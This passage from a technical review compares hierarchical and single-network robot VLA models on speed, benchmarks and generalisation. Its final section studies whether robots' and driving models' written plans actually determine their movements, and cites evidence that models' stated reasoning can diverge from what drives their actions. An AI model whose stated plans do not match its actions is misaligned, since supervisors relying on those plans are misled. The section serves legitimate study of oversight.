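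The test rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but the two systems also differ in capacity and training signal. Hi Robot uses two VLMs of 3 billion parameters each and π0 uses one, so the hierarchy has about twice the capacity. Hi Robot's planner learns to name the right subtask, so training penalizes it directly for choosing the wrong object. π0 learns only to reproduce the movement. Reaching for a paper cup and reaching for the plastic cup beside it are similar movements, so training penalizes π0 only slightly for confusing them, even though the difference matters a great deal to the user.

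π0 may also be an unusually weak opponent in this test, because it lacks knowledge insulation to protect its VLM from the action expert's early errors. Hi Robot is less affected because its motor policy receives only short, familiar commands, while the planner has no action expert. A single network with knowledge insulation and the same synthetic requests would be a stronger test of whether the hierarchy is necessary.

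A hierarchy isn't sufficient either. The planner trained without synthetic requests named objects that were present and actions that made sense, but it put pickles in the sandwich of someone who had said they were allergic to them.

### General-purpose models as planners in 2026

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (October 2026) tests whether general-purpose models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, can plan for robots without special training. Its results for ten models in several simulated environments suggest that they can, but not reliably.

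In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the models put an object in the right place in 17 of 40 attempts. When the task involved two objects, they succeeded in 10 of 50. If each object independently had the same 17-in-40 chance, the models would place both correctly about 18% of the time, close to the 20% observed. Most of the drop may therefore come from needing more than one success, as in the nine-step example.

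The models differ widely. On the tasks with two objects, four of the ten models failed every time, while the best succeeded in four of five attempts. With so few attempts per model, the exact ranking is unreliable. Success also depends on the environment. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September 2026, completed only 2 of the 13 tasks in a set called HumanCLAW, and both involved navigation.

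The Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had general-purpose models control robots with and without pretrained motor policies. When the models had only low-level control methods, newer ones got better at reaching for, touching and grasping objects, but completed the whole task in at most 5.5% of attempts. The models did better when they could call pretrained policies, including VLAs. Removing the motor model is therefore at least as damaging as removing the planner, even for models that can describe the task well.

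In the same tests, models still failed when they had to remember a space reliably, work out their own position, or carry out a long plan without checking the results along the way. Hi Robot's planner and Gemini's orchestrator avoid the last problem because they keep checking new images.

### Does the gain come from writing the steps?

A single network that writes before it acts could learn from written steps during training and then skip them on the robot. Whether that would work depends on where the benefit comes from:

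S_written − S_plain = (S_silent − S_plain) + (S_written − S_silent)

S_plain is the score of a model trained without written steps. S_silent is the score of a model that was trained on them but doesn't write them when it controls the robot, and S_written is its score when it does. S_silent − S_plain is the benefit of training on the steps, and S_written − S_silent is the benefit of writing them at run time.

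Kadam and Parsa give the gain from embodied chain-of-thought as 28 percentage points for OpenVLA. This total doesn't show how much of the gain comes from training on the reasoning text and how much comes from generating it at run time. If a model trained on the text but run without generating it kept 20 of the 28 points, a developer could drop the text and get a much faster robot while losing 8 points. If the model kept only 5, dropping the text would lose 23 points.

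Google DeepMind measured the second bracket by running the same trained thinking VLA with thinking on and off, on about 30 instructions across three robots. Most of the instructions list several actions in a fixed order, such as "Open the middle drawer, then left, then right". A robot that opens all three in that order scores 1, one that stops after the second drawer scores 0.6, and one that starts with the wrong drawer scores 0. A few instructions state only the goal, such as "pack all the gifts".

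Thinking clearly improved progress scores. Since the weights were the same in both conditions, the difference can't come from better training. The traces may help most by keeping track of the order of steps. A camera image shows which drawers are open, but without a written step such as "open the left drawer", the network must work out which drawer comes next from the image and the full instruction each time it produces joint movements.

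The test is an imperfect measure of the second bracket. If the model wrote traces in almost all of its training examples, it could score worse without them than a model that had practised acting both ways. Some of the apparent benefit of writing traces would then come from the model's lack of practice at acting without them.

### Training a model to do without the text

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) examines why reasoning text helps robots and uses the explanations to design simpler training methods, called ECoT-Lite.

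One explanation is that learning to write the text improves the network's features. To predict "the plate is left of the glass", the network has to represent where both objects are, and it can use the same features to produce the movement. If this explanation is right, the model doesn't need to generate the text while it controls the robot. A developer can train it on reasoning text before the robot data, or on a mix of the two, and then run it as an ordinary VLA.

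Reasoning dropout has the same goal, but it works by leaving the reasoning out of some training examples. The model learns both to write reasoning before acting and to go straight from the image to the movement, so the robot can skip the text without putting the model in an unfamiliar situation.

The text might also work as scaffolding that makes the movement easier to learn. Here the model receives the reasoning in its input during training but doesn't have to produce it. Some examples again leave the reasoning out, so the model doesn't come to depend on it.

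Finally, the content of the reasoning text might matter less than the extra computation it allows, since each added token gives the network another round of computation before it acts. To test this, the researchers replaced the reasoning with "thinking tokens", choosing their number at random from the range of lengths found in the real reasoning text. If these worked as well as the real text, the benefit would come from the extra computation rather than the words.

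Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to read the robot's plan. If the benefit comes mainly from better features or scaffolding, the developer can remove the text after training. If it comes from extra computation, meaningless tokens would work equally well. The text is useful to the robot only if its actions improve because the model can use what it has just written.

### The incentive to keep the text

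Developers have a practical reason to remove the text, since it delays every movement that has to wait for it. ECoT-Lite's main attraction is that its policies avoid this delay. The text can also be easy to remove from a finished product. With π0.5, for example, a developer could pass the user's request straight to the action expert, and the robot would then act without first stating its next step.

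The Gemini result suggests that leaving out the written text would be a mistake for tasks with several steps, where writing improved the robot's performance and so helped both the developer and the supervisor. A short task such as "pick up the cup" needs little planning, and the delay may outweigh the benefit of the text. A developer could also train one model for both modes and turn the text on only for long tasks, or for customers who want to monitor the robot. But the people who most need advance notice may be those standing next to a robot during a quick, simple task, when the text might be off.

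In a hierarchy, the developer can't remove the sentence without replacing it with something else, such as learned features, but its wording can change. *R^3* (2026) describes a reasoner trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to write out its reasoning and then give a robot short instructions. On one task, its instructions were less varied than a Gemini model's and were mostly what the paper calls absolute movement instructions.

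This may be what the motor model needs. If the reward depends on the robot's success, reinforcement learning gives the planner feedback on each command, which Shi and colleagues had wanted for their own planner. Such training would soon discourage commands like GPT-4o's "pick up bermuda triangle". However, a reward for success does not encourage the planner to include the purpose of a movement. An instruction to move an object to a certain place is easy to read and to check against the robot's motion, but it reveals less about the goal than "clear away the empty plates".

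R^3's model writes out its reasoning before each instruction, which fills some of this gap. In a grocery-packing task, the model typically describes what the cameras show and how far the task has progressed before choosing the next step. Sometimes it looks at the scene again and corrects its first interpretation. The motor model needs only the instruction, so a supervisor can see the reasoning behind a movement only if the developer saves and displays it.

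## Tests of speed, dexterity and generalisation

A planner helps most when a task has many steps or an instruction has exceptions, and putting one bottle in a rack involves neither. On short or delicate tasks like this, splitting the network can help only through quicker reactions or better movements, and it may reduce performance if the motor policy is too small or learns too little from the reasoner.

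### What the published speeds measure

Developers report speed in different units. Kadam and Parsa collected the numbers for π0, GR00T N1 and Gemini Robotics, and Figure published those for Helix in its announcement.

| Model | Computing time | Commands per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 73 ms per chunk of 50 actions | Up to 50 | One RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card |
| GR00T N1 | 64 ms per chunk of 16 actions | 120 | One L40, a data-centre card |
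| Gemini Robotics | About 250 ms from image to chunk | 50 | Cloud service and the robot's own computer |
| Helix | 7 to 9 new vectors a second | 200 | Two separate chips |

Which model is fastest depends on the measure. GR00T N1 computes a chunk slightly faster than π0 (0.064 versus 0.073 seconds), but its chunks are shorter (16 versus 50 actions). π0 therefore computes about 685 actions per second and GR00T N1 computes 250, both far more than their robots execute. Helix sends commands at the highest rate, but if its cameras deliver 30 images a second, it has a new image only for every sixth or seventh command.

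Sun, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate*, define a policy's action frequency as

f_action = N_chunk × f_infer

where N_chunk is the number of actions in a chunk and f_infer is how often the network runs per second. They warn that this doesn't measure how quickly the robot responds to what it sees. Their own table lists π0 at 50 hertz, from ten runs a second with five actions each. π0's developers also report 50 hertz, but they mean the rate at which the motors receive commands. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-in-Slow*, list π0 at 13.8 hertz, because they count one action per run.

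Differences in hardware also complicate speed comparisons. OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on an RTX 4090, but in tests for TinyVLA, a smaller model, it took 292 milliseconds per action, or 3.4 actions a second, on an A6000. VLA-Perf, a tool that Kadam and Parsa describe, calculates the delay for different designs on the robot, on a nearby computer and in the cloud to make such figures comparable.

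When a diner reaches for her plate, the relevant reaction time runs from the moment her hand enters the camera's view to a change in the robot arm's movement. Gemini Robotics' latency of 250 milliseconds is the closest figure to this, because it covers the full process from camera image to action chunk. But it excludes the wait for the next image and the time needed to execute any remaining actions from earlier chunks.

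Using a smaller model can also save time. TinyVLA, with 1 billion parameters, takes 14 milliseconds on the same card on which OpenVLA takes 292. The case for splitting a model is stronger when the large network is far from the robot. AsyncVLA, a navigation model, keeps its large network on a remote workstation and a small adapter on the robot, and tolerates delays of up to six seconds. It reached its goal without a collision in 85% of trials among pedestrians. These results are weaker evidence about robot arms, because directions to a doorway are more likely than the position of a plate to still be correct after six seconds.

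### A fast module made from the slow model

Most motor policies in dual systems start out untrained, so the only web knowledge they can use is what the VLM passes on. Chen and colleagues avoided this by building the motor policy out of the VLM itself. Their model contains a language model with 7 billion parameters in 32 sequential blocks. The last two blocks complete the slow model's reasoning and also run on their own as the fast module.

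On a slow pass, the model processes a camera image and the instruction, and stores the features from an intermediate block. On each fast pass, the last two blocks combine these stored features with the latest image, the state of the robot's body and a point cloud (a set of 3D points on the surfaces in view). These blocks then turn noise into an action by diffusion. The model runs four fast passes for every slow one.

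Two objectives share the training:

L = L_fast + L_slow

L_fast is the error in removing noise from recorded actions, and L_slow is the usual next-token prediction error, where each token represents part of an action or a written plan. Training without L_slow lowered the average success rate from 69% to 62%. As with knowledge insulation, the robot performed better when the VLM had its own training task.

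Chen and colleagues compared Fast-in-Slow with four other models on ten simulated tasks, such as closing a laptop and putting a wine bottle in a rack. Each model learned from 100 demonstrations per task.

| Model | Average success | Actions per second, one per run |
|---|---|---|
| ManipLLM | 38% | 2.2 |
| OpenVLA | 40% | 6.3 |
| π0 | 55% | 13.8 |
| CogACT | 61% | 9.8 |
| Fast-in-Slow | 69% | 21.9 |

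Fast-in-Slow had the best score on five tasks and tied for the best on three. The researchers report running 20 attempts per task and repeating this three times. Yet every single-task score is a multiple of 5%, a pattern that averages over 60 attempts would rarely produce. Either they rounded the scores or each one reflects only 20 attempts. The number of attempts matters because Fast-in-Slow's lead over CogACT is borderline with 200 attempts per model but clear with 600.

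The ranking doesn't show that the shared blocks were responsible. Fast-in-Slow's language model is more than twice the size of π0's, and its point clouds provide depth, which improved its results. The researchers also chose the best settings on the same ten tasks they used for the comparison.

Their ablations, which change one part of the model at a time, included varying the number of blocks in the fast module. Success was 49% with one block, 69% with two, 66% with four and 64% with eight. So a motor network can be too small, as Generalist's results suggested, but two blocks were enough here, only about a sixteenth of the language model.

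Chen and colleagues also varied the number of fast passes per slow pass from one to eight, and four worked best. Refreshing the slow model's features at every step was therefore worse than reusing them for four, even ignoring the extra time it takes. They suggest that reuse gives the fast module richer information, because its images are newer than the stored features. Cui and colleagues also saw no benefit from constant updates, as they found hardly any difference between 1 and 60 steps per update.

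The abstract of *Fast-in-Slow* reports a control frequency of 117.7 hertz. This figure counts actions, and each run of the network produces eight, so the network runs only 14.7 times a second. Counted the same way, π0 reaches 685 hertz on the same type of graphics card. Both speeds for Fast-in-Slow are averages, because its slow and fast parts share one card and the fast part has to wait during each slow pass.

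On two real two-armed robots, Fast-in-Slow succeeded in 68% of attempts on one and 74% on the other, compared with 59% and 61% for π0. Each robot attempted four tasks 20 times each. Fast-in-Slow's largest lead over π0 was in folding a towel and putting it in a bucket.

Chen and colleagues then repeated one task per robot with unfamiliar objects, a cluttered background or different lighting, and report that Fast-in-Slow generalised better. They mostly support this with relative losses, which favour the model that starts higher. On the first robot, unfamiliar objects reduced Fast-in-Slow's success rate by 21% and π0's by 27%, but both lost 15 percentage points. Both lost 20 points with clutter, and π0 lost five points less than Fast-in-Slow under new lighting. On the second robot, Fast-in-Slow lost five to ten points less than π0 in all three conditions, a difference of one or two attempts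 out of 20.

### A learned vector against a sentence

*Fast-in-Slow* compares a learned interface only with other learned interfaces. *From LLMs to Actions* (2024), which introduced LCB (Latent Codes as Bridges), also tests a text interface, with the same VLM and the same original motor policy. The tests run in Language Table, a simulator in which a robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat surface.

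In the reasoning tasks, the instruction doesn't name the block. The robot has to find the one closest to a given corner and push it to another block of the same colour or shape. With the text link, the 7-billion-parameter VLM learns to translate the instruction into a direct command of a kind the motor policy can follow. With the learned link, the motor policy receives a vector made from the features of LCB's special token.

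The trained text link did about as well as an oracle that always gave the motor policy the correct command, and the vector did as well or slightly better. On longer tasks, such as sorting all the red blocks into a corner, the vector beat every text link, including one that used GPT-4V, a larger general-purpose model.

The oracle always chooses the right block, so an advantage over it must mean either that the vector conveyed something the command left out or that the motor policy had improved. The second explanation is plausible, because LCB trains the VLM and the motor policy together, while the text links use the original motor policy. Even on Language Table's ordinary tasks, where the instruction already names the blocks, LCB raised the success rate from 77% to 80%. LCB's developers suspect that the more flexible vector and the VLM's additional capacity both helped.

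The comparison therefore changes both the medium and the training. It also can't test the main argument for a vector, which is that some movements are hard to put into words. LCB's developers give the example of dancing to a song, but all their Language Table tasks involve pushing blocks, which a short sentence describes well. They also found that they had to keep the vector close to the meaning of such a sentence, so they added a training term that compares the vector with a frozen text model's output for the correct command. Without this constraint, the vector might have carried more information or become unusable.

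As in the tests of Fast-in-Slow, the VLM could run slowly. It sent a new vector every 40 steps, and more frequent updates brought no significant benefit.

LCB also outperformed its motor policy alone on reworded CALVIN instructions, completing an average of 1.78 instructions in each five-instruction sequence, against 1.42. That baseline had no VLM, so the result supports adding one but doesn't show whether to connect it by vector or by text.

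### Two complete policies and a switch

Sun and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, removed the interface between the two networks. In their system, EMS (Environment-aware Model Selection), each network can carry out the task alone. The slow one is π0, and the fast one is a small policy that runs at about 100 hertz. Each time the robot finishes an action or chunk, a third, tiny network selects which of the two acts next.

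The two policies have to produce similar motions, or the arm could jerk at each switch, as it can between mismatched action chunks. The researchers therefore trained the fast policy from scratch on π0's successful runs. When they used human demonstrations instead, average success fell by 4.8 points. At each handover, the software also averages one action from each policy, which is safe only if both are following similar paths.

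The switching network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task and an equal penalty for failing. In simulation, it called π0 mainly at the start, during grasps, between stages of a task and after errors.

| What controls the robot | LIBERO, average success | Stacking bowls on real robots | Average time, real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 87.0% | 6 of 10 | 18 s |
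| π0 alone | 94.2% | 10 of 10 | 29 s |
| Both, with the learned switch | 92.4% | 7 of 10 | 23 s |

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm, and each score in the table comes from 50 attempts at each of 40 tasks. The real robots used a different fast policy from the one in simulation. With the learned switch, π0 supplied about 13% of the actions. A fixed schedule that used π0 for 25% of them scored only 90.4%, so the timing of the large model's actions mattered more than their number.

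On average, EMS did worse than π0 alone. On the suite with the longest tasks, it scored 85.4% to π0's 85.2%, a difference of one success in 500 attempts. EMS's advantage is supposed to be speed, which Sun and colleagues put at 93.4 hertz in simulation. They appear to have averaged the two policies' rates, weighted by each policy's share of actions. But π0's actions take twice as long, so the true average is about 88 hertz, compared with 80 for the fixed schedule.

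On the real robots, the switch saved six seconds per attempt but led to three fewer successes in ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rates differ. If these results held and failures took as long as successes, π0 alone would stack about 124 pairs of bowls an hour and EMS about 110. The researchers say that most failures occurred when the right arm strayed under the fast policy.

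In a harder simulated task, where a bottle and a basket could be anywhere within reach, the fast policy succeeded 20% of the time, π0 56% and EMS 50%. The switch used π0 for 63% of the actions, so it could save less time.

Sun and colleagues keep the switch fast by giving it only the robot's own state, such as the gripper's position and whether it is open. The term "environment-aware" in the system's name therefore overstates what the switch can do. Without camera input, it can't bring in the larger model in response to a diner's hand, so whichever policy is in control has to detect the hand.

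### Data and training recipes

Each of these comparisons favours its authors' own design, and most also change something besides the design. The training recipe alone can change results by more than any of the leads above. OpenVLA averaged 76.5% on LIBERO with its original training. OpenVLA-OFT, which keeps the same VLM and adds no second network but produces its actions differently, averaged 97.1%.

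SimVLA's developers argue that many gains credited to new architectures are hard to separate from differences in training. To make this case, they joined a VLM with half a billion parameters to a small flow-matching module and standardised the training. According to Kadam and Parsa, the model scored 98.6% on LIBERO without any pretraining on robot data, as high as models many times its size. Comparing a new design with an older model's published score may mostly measure what people have learned about fine-tuning since then.

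Training data can have as much influence as design. For *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues, mostly from the Toyota Research Institute, trained 89 policies with the same basic architecture on different data. They tested the policies in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts. Image-and-text data and recordings from other kinds of robot made the policies better at unseen tasks, unfamiliar scenes and following instructions. Neither made a statistically significant difference on tasks the policies had practised. If a dual system is trained on a broader mixture of data, better generalisation could therefore be wrongly credited to its design.

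That study's architecture passes a single compact vector from the VLM to the action module, and in ablations this representation improved performance on unseen tasks and in unfamiliar scenes. A narrow connection might keep the motor policy from relying on irrelevant details of the image, such as the colour of the table. This would count against the idea that a wider interface is always better.

Practice also improves speed and dexterity. Physical Intelligence's RECAP method trains a model on demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections, and labels each action by how much better than expected it turned out. Its tests covered folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest of these tasks, RECAP more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

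Results on humanoid robots, which have to balance while they work, give some support for splitting. WholeBodyVLA pairs a VLA with a separately trained policy for movements such as squatting and turning. It averaged 78% on a real humanoid, while OpenVLA-OFT reached 56.7%. But WholeBodyVLA also learned from videos of people and had a motor policy trained specifically for such movements, so the split can't explain the whole 21-point gap.

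### High scores in familiar scenes

Even with matched data and training recipes, LIBERO would leave almost no room for a better design to score higher, because several models already score between 97% and 99%. These scores also depend heavily on the test scenes resembling the training scenes.

When LIBERO-PRO moved objects slightly from their training positions, π0's success rate fell from above 90% to 0%, and OpenVLA's also fell to 0%. π0.5 did better, but succeeded only 38% of the time on one group of tasks. In LIBERO-Plus, a separate test with seven kinds of change, a new camera angle or starting pose could cut success from about 95% to below 30%. Many models also largely ignored the instruction.

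A model can do well in a fixed scene by reproducing the movements that usually work there, with little need to understand the instruction, so a better reasoner, or a better link to the reasoner, can do little to improve the score. The original LIBERO benchmark therefore can't show whether splitting a model into two systems helps a robot generalise.

Simulations can also fail to show the disadvantage of a slow network. In the simulations that Sun and colleagues ran, actions happen at fixed intervals, whereas on a real robot the timing depends on the computer, the sensors and the motors. A simulator that waits for the next action pauses the scene while the network computes, but real objects keep moving.

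### Product claims and independent leaderboards

Companies often present their newest models with demonstrations of dexterity instead of comparable scores. On the product page *Gemini Robotics 2*, which has a waiting list for testers, Google DeepMind says that the model can screw in a light bulb and tie knots. These tasks are harder than picking up a plate, because a bulb needs controlled force and a rope changes shape as the robot pulls it. But the page gives no success rates, just as Figure gave no error rates for Helix 02. It also presents the VLA and the planner as one system, so if the planner guided the robot in tying a knot, the demonstration wouldn't show what the VLA can do alone.

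Independent evaluations reduce the developers' influence. RoboArena runs tests at seven institutions that use the same type of robot. An evaluator compares two policies without knowing which is which, and the organisers combine more than 600 such comparisons into a ranking. Kadam and Parsa say this method ranks policies more accurately than tests at a single site.

*RoboDojo* (2026) combines a simulated benchmark with tests on real robots under standardised conditions. Its real-world leaderboard, which the organisers update continuously, lists each policy's score and success rate on tasks such as putting something in a safe and inserting tubes. It also lists results for a person operating the same robots by remote control, which helps to separate the limits of the policy from those of the hardware. If a skilled operator inserts the tubes only 80% of the time, a policy that succeeds 75% of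 the time has little room to improve with that arm.

RoboDojo's table lists entries by policy and robot but has no column for the architecture or for a planner above the policy. This may not matter to someone choosing a robot, but a separate category for systems with a planner would help someone deciding whether to split a network, because the planner in the Gemini Robotics 1.5 tests roughly doubled progress scores on long tasks. Even with that category, the leaderboard would compare finished systems that differ in data and training recipe as well as architecture.

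### The comparison that would settle it

A decisive test would change only the interface and hold the data, total number of parameters and hardware constant. The tests of LCB show why such a test needs at least three versions of the same robot. When the interface is a learned vector, training can use errors in the robot's movement to adjust the VLM. Ordinary training can't do this through a written sentence, because there is no gradual change from one word to the next.

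| Version | What the motor policy receives | Do movement errors adjust the VLM? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Learned vector | Yes |
| B | Learned vector | No |
| C | Sentence | No |

Comparing A with B would measure the value of joint training, and comparing B with C would measure the value of the vector itself. A fourth version, with a π0-style connection at every layer, would test whether a single vector carries too little information. The motor policy would need the same camera images in every version, since Fast-in-Slow's results improved with extra input.

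The researchers would also need to test each version twice, once in a simulator that waits for the network and once in real time. If the sentence version did as well as the vector version when the simulator waited but worse in real time, the problem would be the delay from writing the sentence. If it did worse in both tests, the sentence would be leaving out information needed to control the arm.

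The tasks should include some that are hard to describe, such as tying a knot, and the scenes should differ from those in training. The tests would need many more attempts than usual. If two versions have true success rates of 60% and 70%, each needs about 350 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Chen and colleagues made 80 attempts per model on each real robot, and Sun and colleagues made ten.

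## Whether the written plan determines the movement

Comparing vectors with sentences would show how much performance a robot loses when its plan is written in sentences. The benefit to people depends on the plan's faithfulness, the degree to which it determines the robot's actions. A robot can write a correct plan and still move exactly as it would have without one. Someone who read that plan before reaching across the table could not rely on it to predict where the arm would go.

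### What each structure guarantees

In Kadam and Parsa's factorisation of a hierarchy, the user's instruction ℓ_t reaches the motor policy only through the planner's output z_t. Once z_t, the images and the joint angles are fixed, the instruction makes no difference:

π(A_t | I_t, q_t, z_t, ℓ_t) = π_low(A_t | I_t, q_t, z_t)

This follows from the design, so it needs no experiment. But the motor policy also receives the images, so a change in the scene can change the movement even if the written plan stays the same.

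A single network that writes its steps usually keeps the instruction in view while it acts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, give the training loss for the actions of such a model as

L_act = −Σ log π(a_t | o_t, ℓʳ, ℓᵍ)

Here ℓᵍ is the user's instruction, ℓʳ is the written step, and o_t includes only the images and the state of the robot's body. The sum runs over the moments that the written step covers. No term in this formula rewards the network for using ℓʳ. If the images and the instruction are enough to predict the recorded action, training can reach a low loss with weights that ignore the written step. This argument shows that a network could ignore its plan, not that any network does. Developers can remove the direct path from instruction to action by computing the actions in a separate pass that omits the instruction, which makes the model a hierarchy with shared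 weights.

*MoTVLA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in between. Its action expert receives the images, the joint angles and the internal features from which the model can also produce a written motion step. It doesn't receive the instruction, so the equation looks like that of a hierarchy. However, the features can hold more information than the written step, so they could carry parts of the instruction that the step leaves out. The arm would move according to the features, while a person would read only the step produced from them.

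Suppose a steak knife lies next to the last plate on the table, and the user says "clear the plates, but don't touch the knife". The robot correctly writes "pick up the plate", but then closes its gripper on the knife.

The written step was correct but left out the user's warning about the knife. In a strict hierarchy, the warning therefore never reached the motor policy and can't have sent the gripper to the knife first, but the sight of the knife might have. If the people who recorded the training data always removed knives before plates, the policy could reach for a knife first whenever one appears in the image.

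A single network can fail in the same way, but there is a second possible cause. If nearly every training instruction containing the word "knife" ended with a knife in the gripper, the action layers may respond to that word in the user's request, even when the written step mentions only the plate. An engineer could check by repeating the moment with the same image, written step and starting noise, but without the user's words about the knife. If the gripper now goes to the plate, the user's words had affected the movement directly rather than through the written step.

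### Correct plans followed by wrong movements

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned π0 to write out all the steps of a task, the completed steps and the next step before acting. On ten long LIBERO tasks that resembled its training data, the text was correct 100% of the time, and most failures came from the actions. In one example, the model planned to pick up a can of soup but took the cream cheese. The researchers changed how the instructions described the objects and traced some of the wrong movements to spurious links between words and objects.

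Their remedy also shows that the text only loosely constrained the movement. For each written step, the model proposes up to ten action sequences, and a simulator predicts the final image each would produce. GPT-4o compares these images with the step, and the robot executes the first sequence that matches. This raised success on the familiar tasks to between 94% and 97%. With a new camera angle and background, the robot succeeded 45% of the time, and the next best method trailed it by more than 17%. The gain came from discarding movements that didn't match the text, so the same written step must have led to some movements that matched it and some that didn't.

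Wu and colleagues define the gap as a mismatch between the plan and the physical outcome. If the plan is to pick up the soup, this definition groups a robot that reaches for the soup and drops it with one that reaches for the cream cheese. The two are very different for a bystander, because only in the first case did the text correctly predict where the arm would go.

### Stated and executed grips

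In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a single network that describes the scene and the robot's next motion in a few sentences before every chunk of ten actions. In simulation, 81% of these texts included an intention to grasp or release something. The researchers compared the distance between the gripper's fingers before each text with the distance during the ten actions that followed.

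The fingers moved more than 2 millimetres in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases. They moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the remaining 76.1%. Results were worst for announced releases, after which the gripper opened in 8.7% of cases and closed in 23.7%.

The 76.1% figure probably overstates the problem. "Pick up the bowl" can correctly describe the intent while the arm is still moving toward the bowl, and ten actions may pass before it gets there. The keyword search couldn't separate such cases from real failures. Movements opposite to the text are harder to explain this way, though in some cases the text may describe a movement the arm was just about to make.

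Karnik and colleagues then replaced the text before the model computed its actions, using the same 100 episodes each time.

| Text used for the actions | Success rate | Gripper commands that differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| "Holding" and "not holding" reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Objects renamed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial relations reversed | 88% | 24.2% |
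| "Grasp" and "release" reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, although 100 episodes can't rule out effects of up to about ten points. The last column shows that the text did influence the gripper. But gibberish changed more commands than reversing "grasp" and "release" did, so the influence had little to do with what the words mean.

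More accurate text didn't improve the robot's performance either. The researchers trained a second model to judge half-finished texts and steer the robot's model towards better wording. Statements about what the gripper was holding went from 69% correct to 90%, while the success rate over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The steering changed the outcome of 145 episodes, 68 for the better and 77 for the worse.

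### When the text is the only clue

The same model gave a very different result when Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, made the instruction and the model's text disagree. They used LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks all start from the same scene, so the image alone can't show which one the user wants. A program swapped object names in the instruction, the model's text or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". Each condition had 600 episodes, 60 per task.

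| Task | Both correct | Text swapped | Instruction swapped, text written from it | Instruction swapped, correct text inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | 100% | 60% | 3% | 90% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 98% | 93% | 30% | 93% |
| Open the middle drawer | 100% | 72% | 0% | 52% |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 98% | 83% | 13% | 33% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 92% | 53% | 0% | 10% |
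| Average of all ten tasks | 97.3% | 76.5% | 11.5% | 59.3% |

The last two columns use the same wrong instruction and differ only in the text. Inserting the correct text raised success on all ten tasks, by an average of 47.8 points, so the model did not take its goal from the image and the instruction alone.

The gap between the first and last columns is the best evidence of a bypass in a robot arm. In a strict hierarchy, a motor policy that received the correct text would do equally well whatever the instruction was, so the two columns would match. Here they differ by 38 points, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15. They caution that the instruction's direct influence may not explain the whole gap. Two contradictory texts might confuse the network, and their method of inserting text doubled the markers around it, with an unknown effect on success.

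Replays of five episodes with swapped text suggest that wrong text misleads the robot when it names an object in the scene. In all five, the instruction correctly told the robot to turn on the stove. In three episodes, the text named something that wasn't in the scene, such as a basket, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot went for it.

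These results conflict less with those of Karnik and colleagues than they seem to. Karnik and colleagues always left the correct instruction in place, so the network could fall back on it when the text was wrong. The effect of wrong text also depends on the scene. In an earlier run across four sets of LIBERO tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that swapped text reduced performance by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three, where the scene does more to determine the task. Some disagreement remains, because the average loss over the four sets is about 8 points, while Karnik and colleagues' interval for renamed objects excludes a loss of more than 5. The two studies also used different edits and scenes, which may explain the remaining difference.

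Trinh and colleagues cite experiments on two other models. One paired each text GraspVLA wrote with the wrong instruction. The robot completed the task in the text in 94.2% of trials and never the one in the instruction. The other tested embodied chain-of-thought, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when people corrected the text once per attempt. Faithfulness to the text therefore varies between models that all write before they act, and with DeepThinkVLA it also varies between tasks.

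Text-only models also vary in how much their answers depend on their written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that cues a model never mentions in its reasoning can shift its answers by up to 36%. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that when a model can't solve a problem without written reasoning, inserting a wrong step into that reasoning changes the final answer.

### Agreement without influence in driving models

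Researchers have tested the link between text and movement most thoroughly in cars. Driving VLAs write a sentence or more about the road and then output a path. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared three of these models in a simulator. They measured how well the text agreed with the driving and what happened when they replaced the text.

A model called ORION had the best agreement between its text and its driving. At low speed, it accelerated in about 96% of the cases in which its text called for acceleration. When a stopped car blocked the road 10 to 20 metres ahead, text and driving agreed 92% of the time for ORION but only 13% for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. In a test that replaced the text on an empty road, however, Alpamayo 1.5 ranked above ORION.

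| Model | Text inserted | Change in predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| ORION, next 3 seconds | Its own text from a moment when it braked | −0.44 m |
| ORION, next 3 seconds | The same words in random order | −0.43 m |
| ORION, next 3 seconds | The word "depicts", repeated | −0.85 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, next 2 seconds | A pedestrian is ahead | −0.35 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, next 2 seconds | A car is ahead | −0.39 m |
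| Alpamayo 1.5, next 2 seconds | Accelerate | +0.08 m |

ORION slowed down as much for scrambled text as for coherent text, and most of all for a meaningless repetition. Its text and its driving probably agree because both depend on the same camera images. Alpamayo 1.5 responded in the direction the words implied. Its text and driving agreed poorly, partly because it braked early and its text still contained instructions to brake after the car had almost stopped. The easiest check for a supervisor is to compare a robot's log with its movements, but that check would have favoured ORION, even though Alpamayo 1.5 was the model that responded to the meaning of the text.

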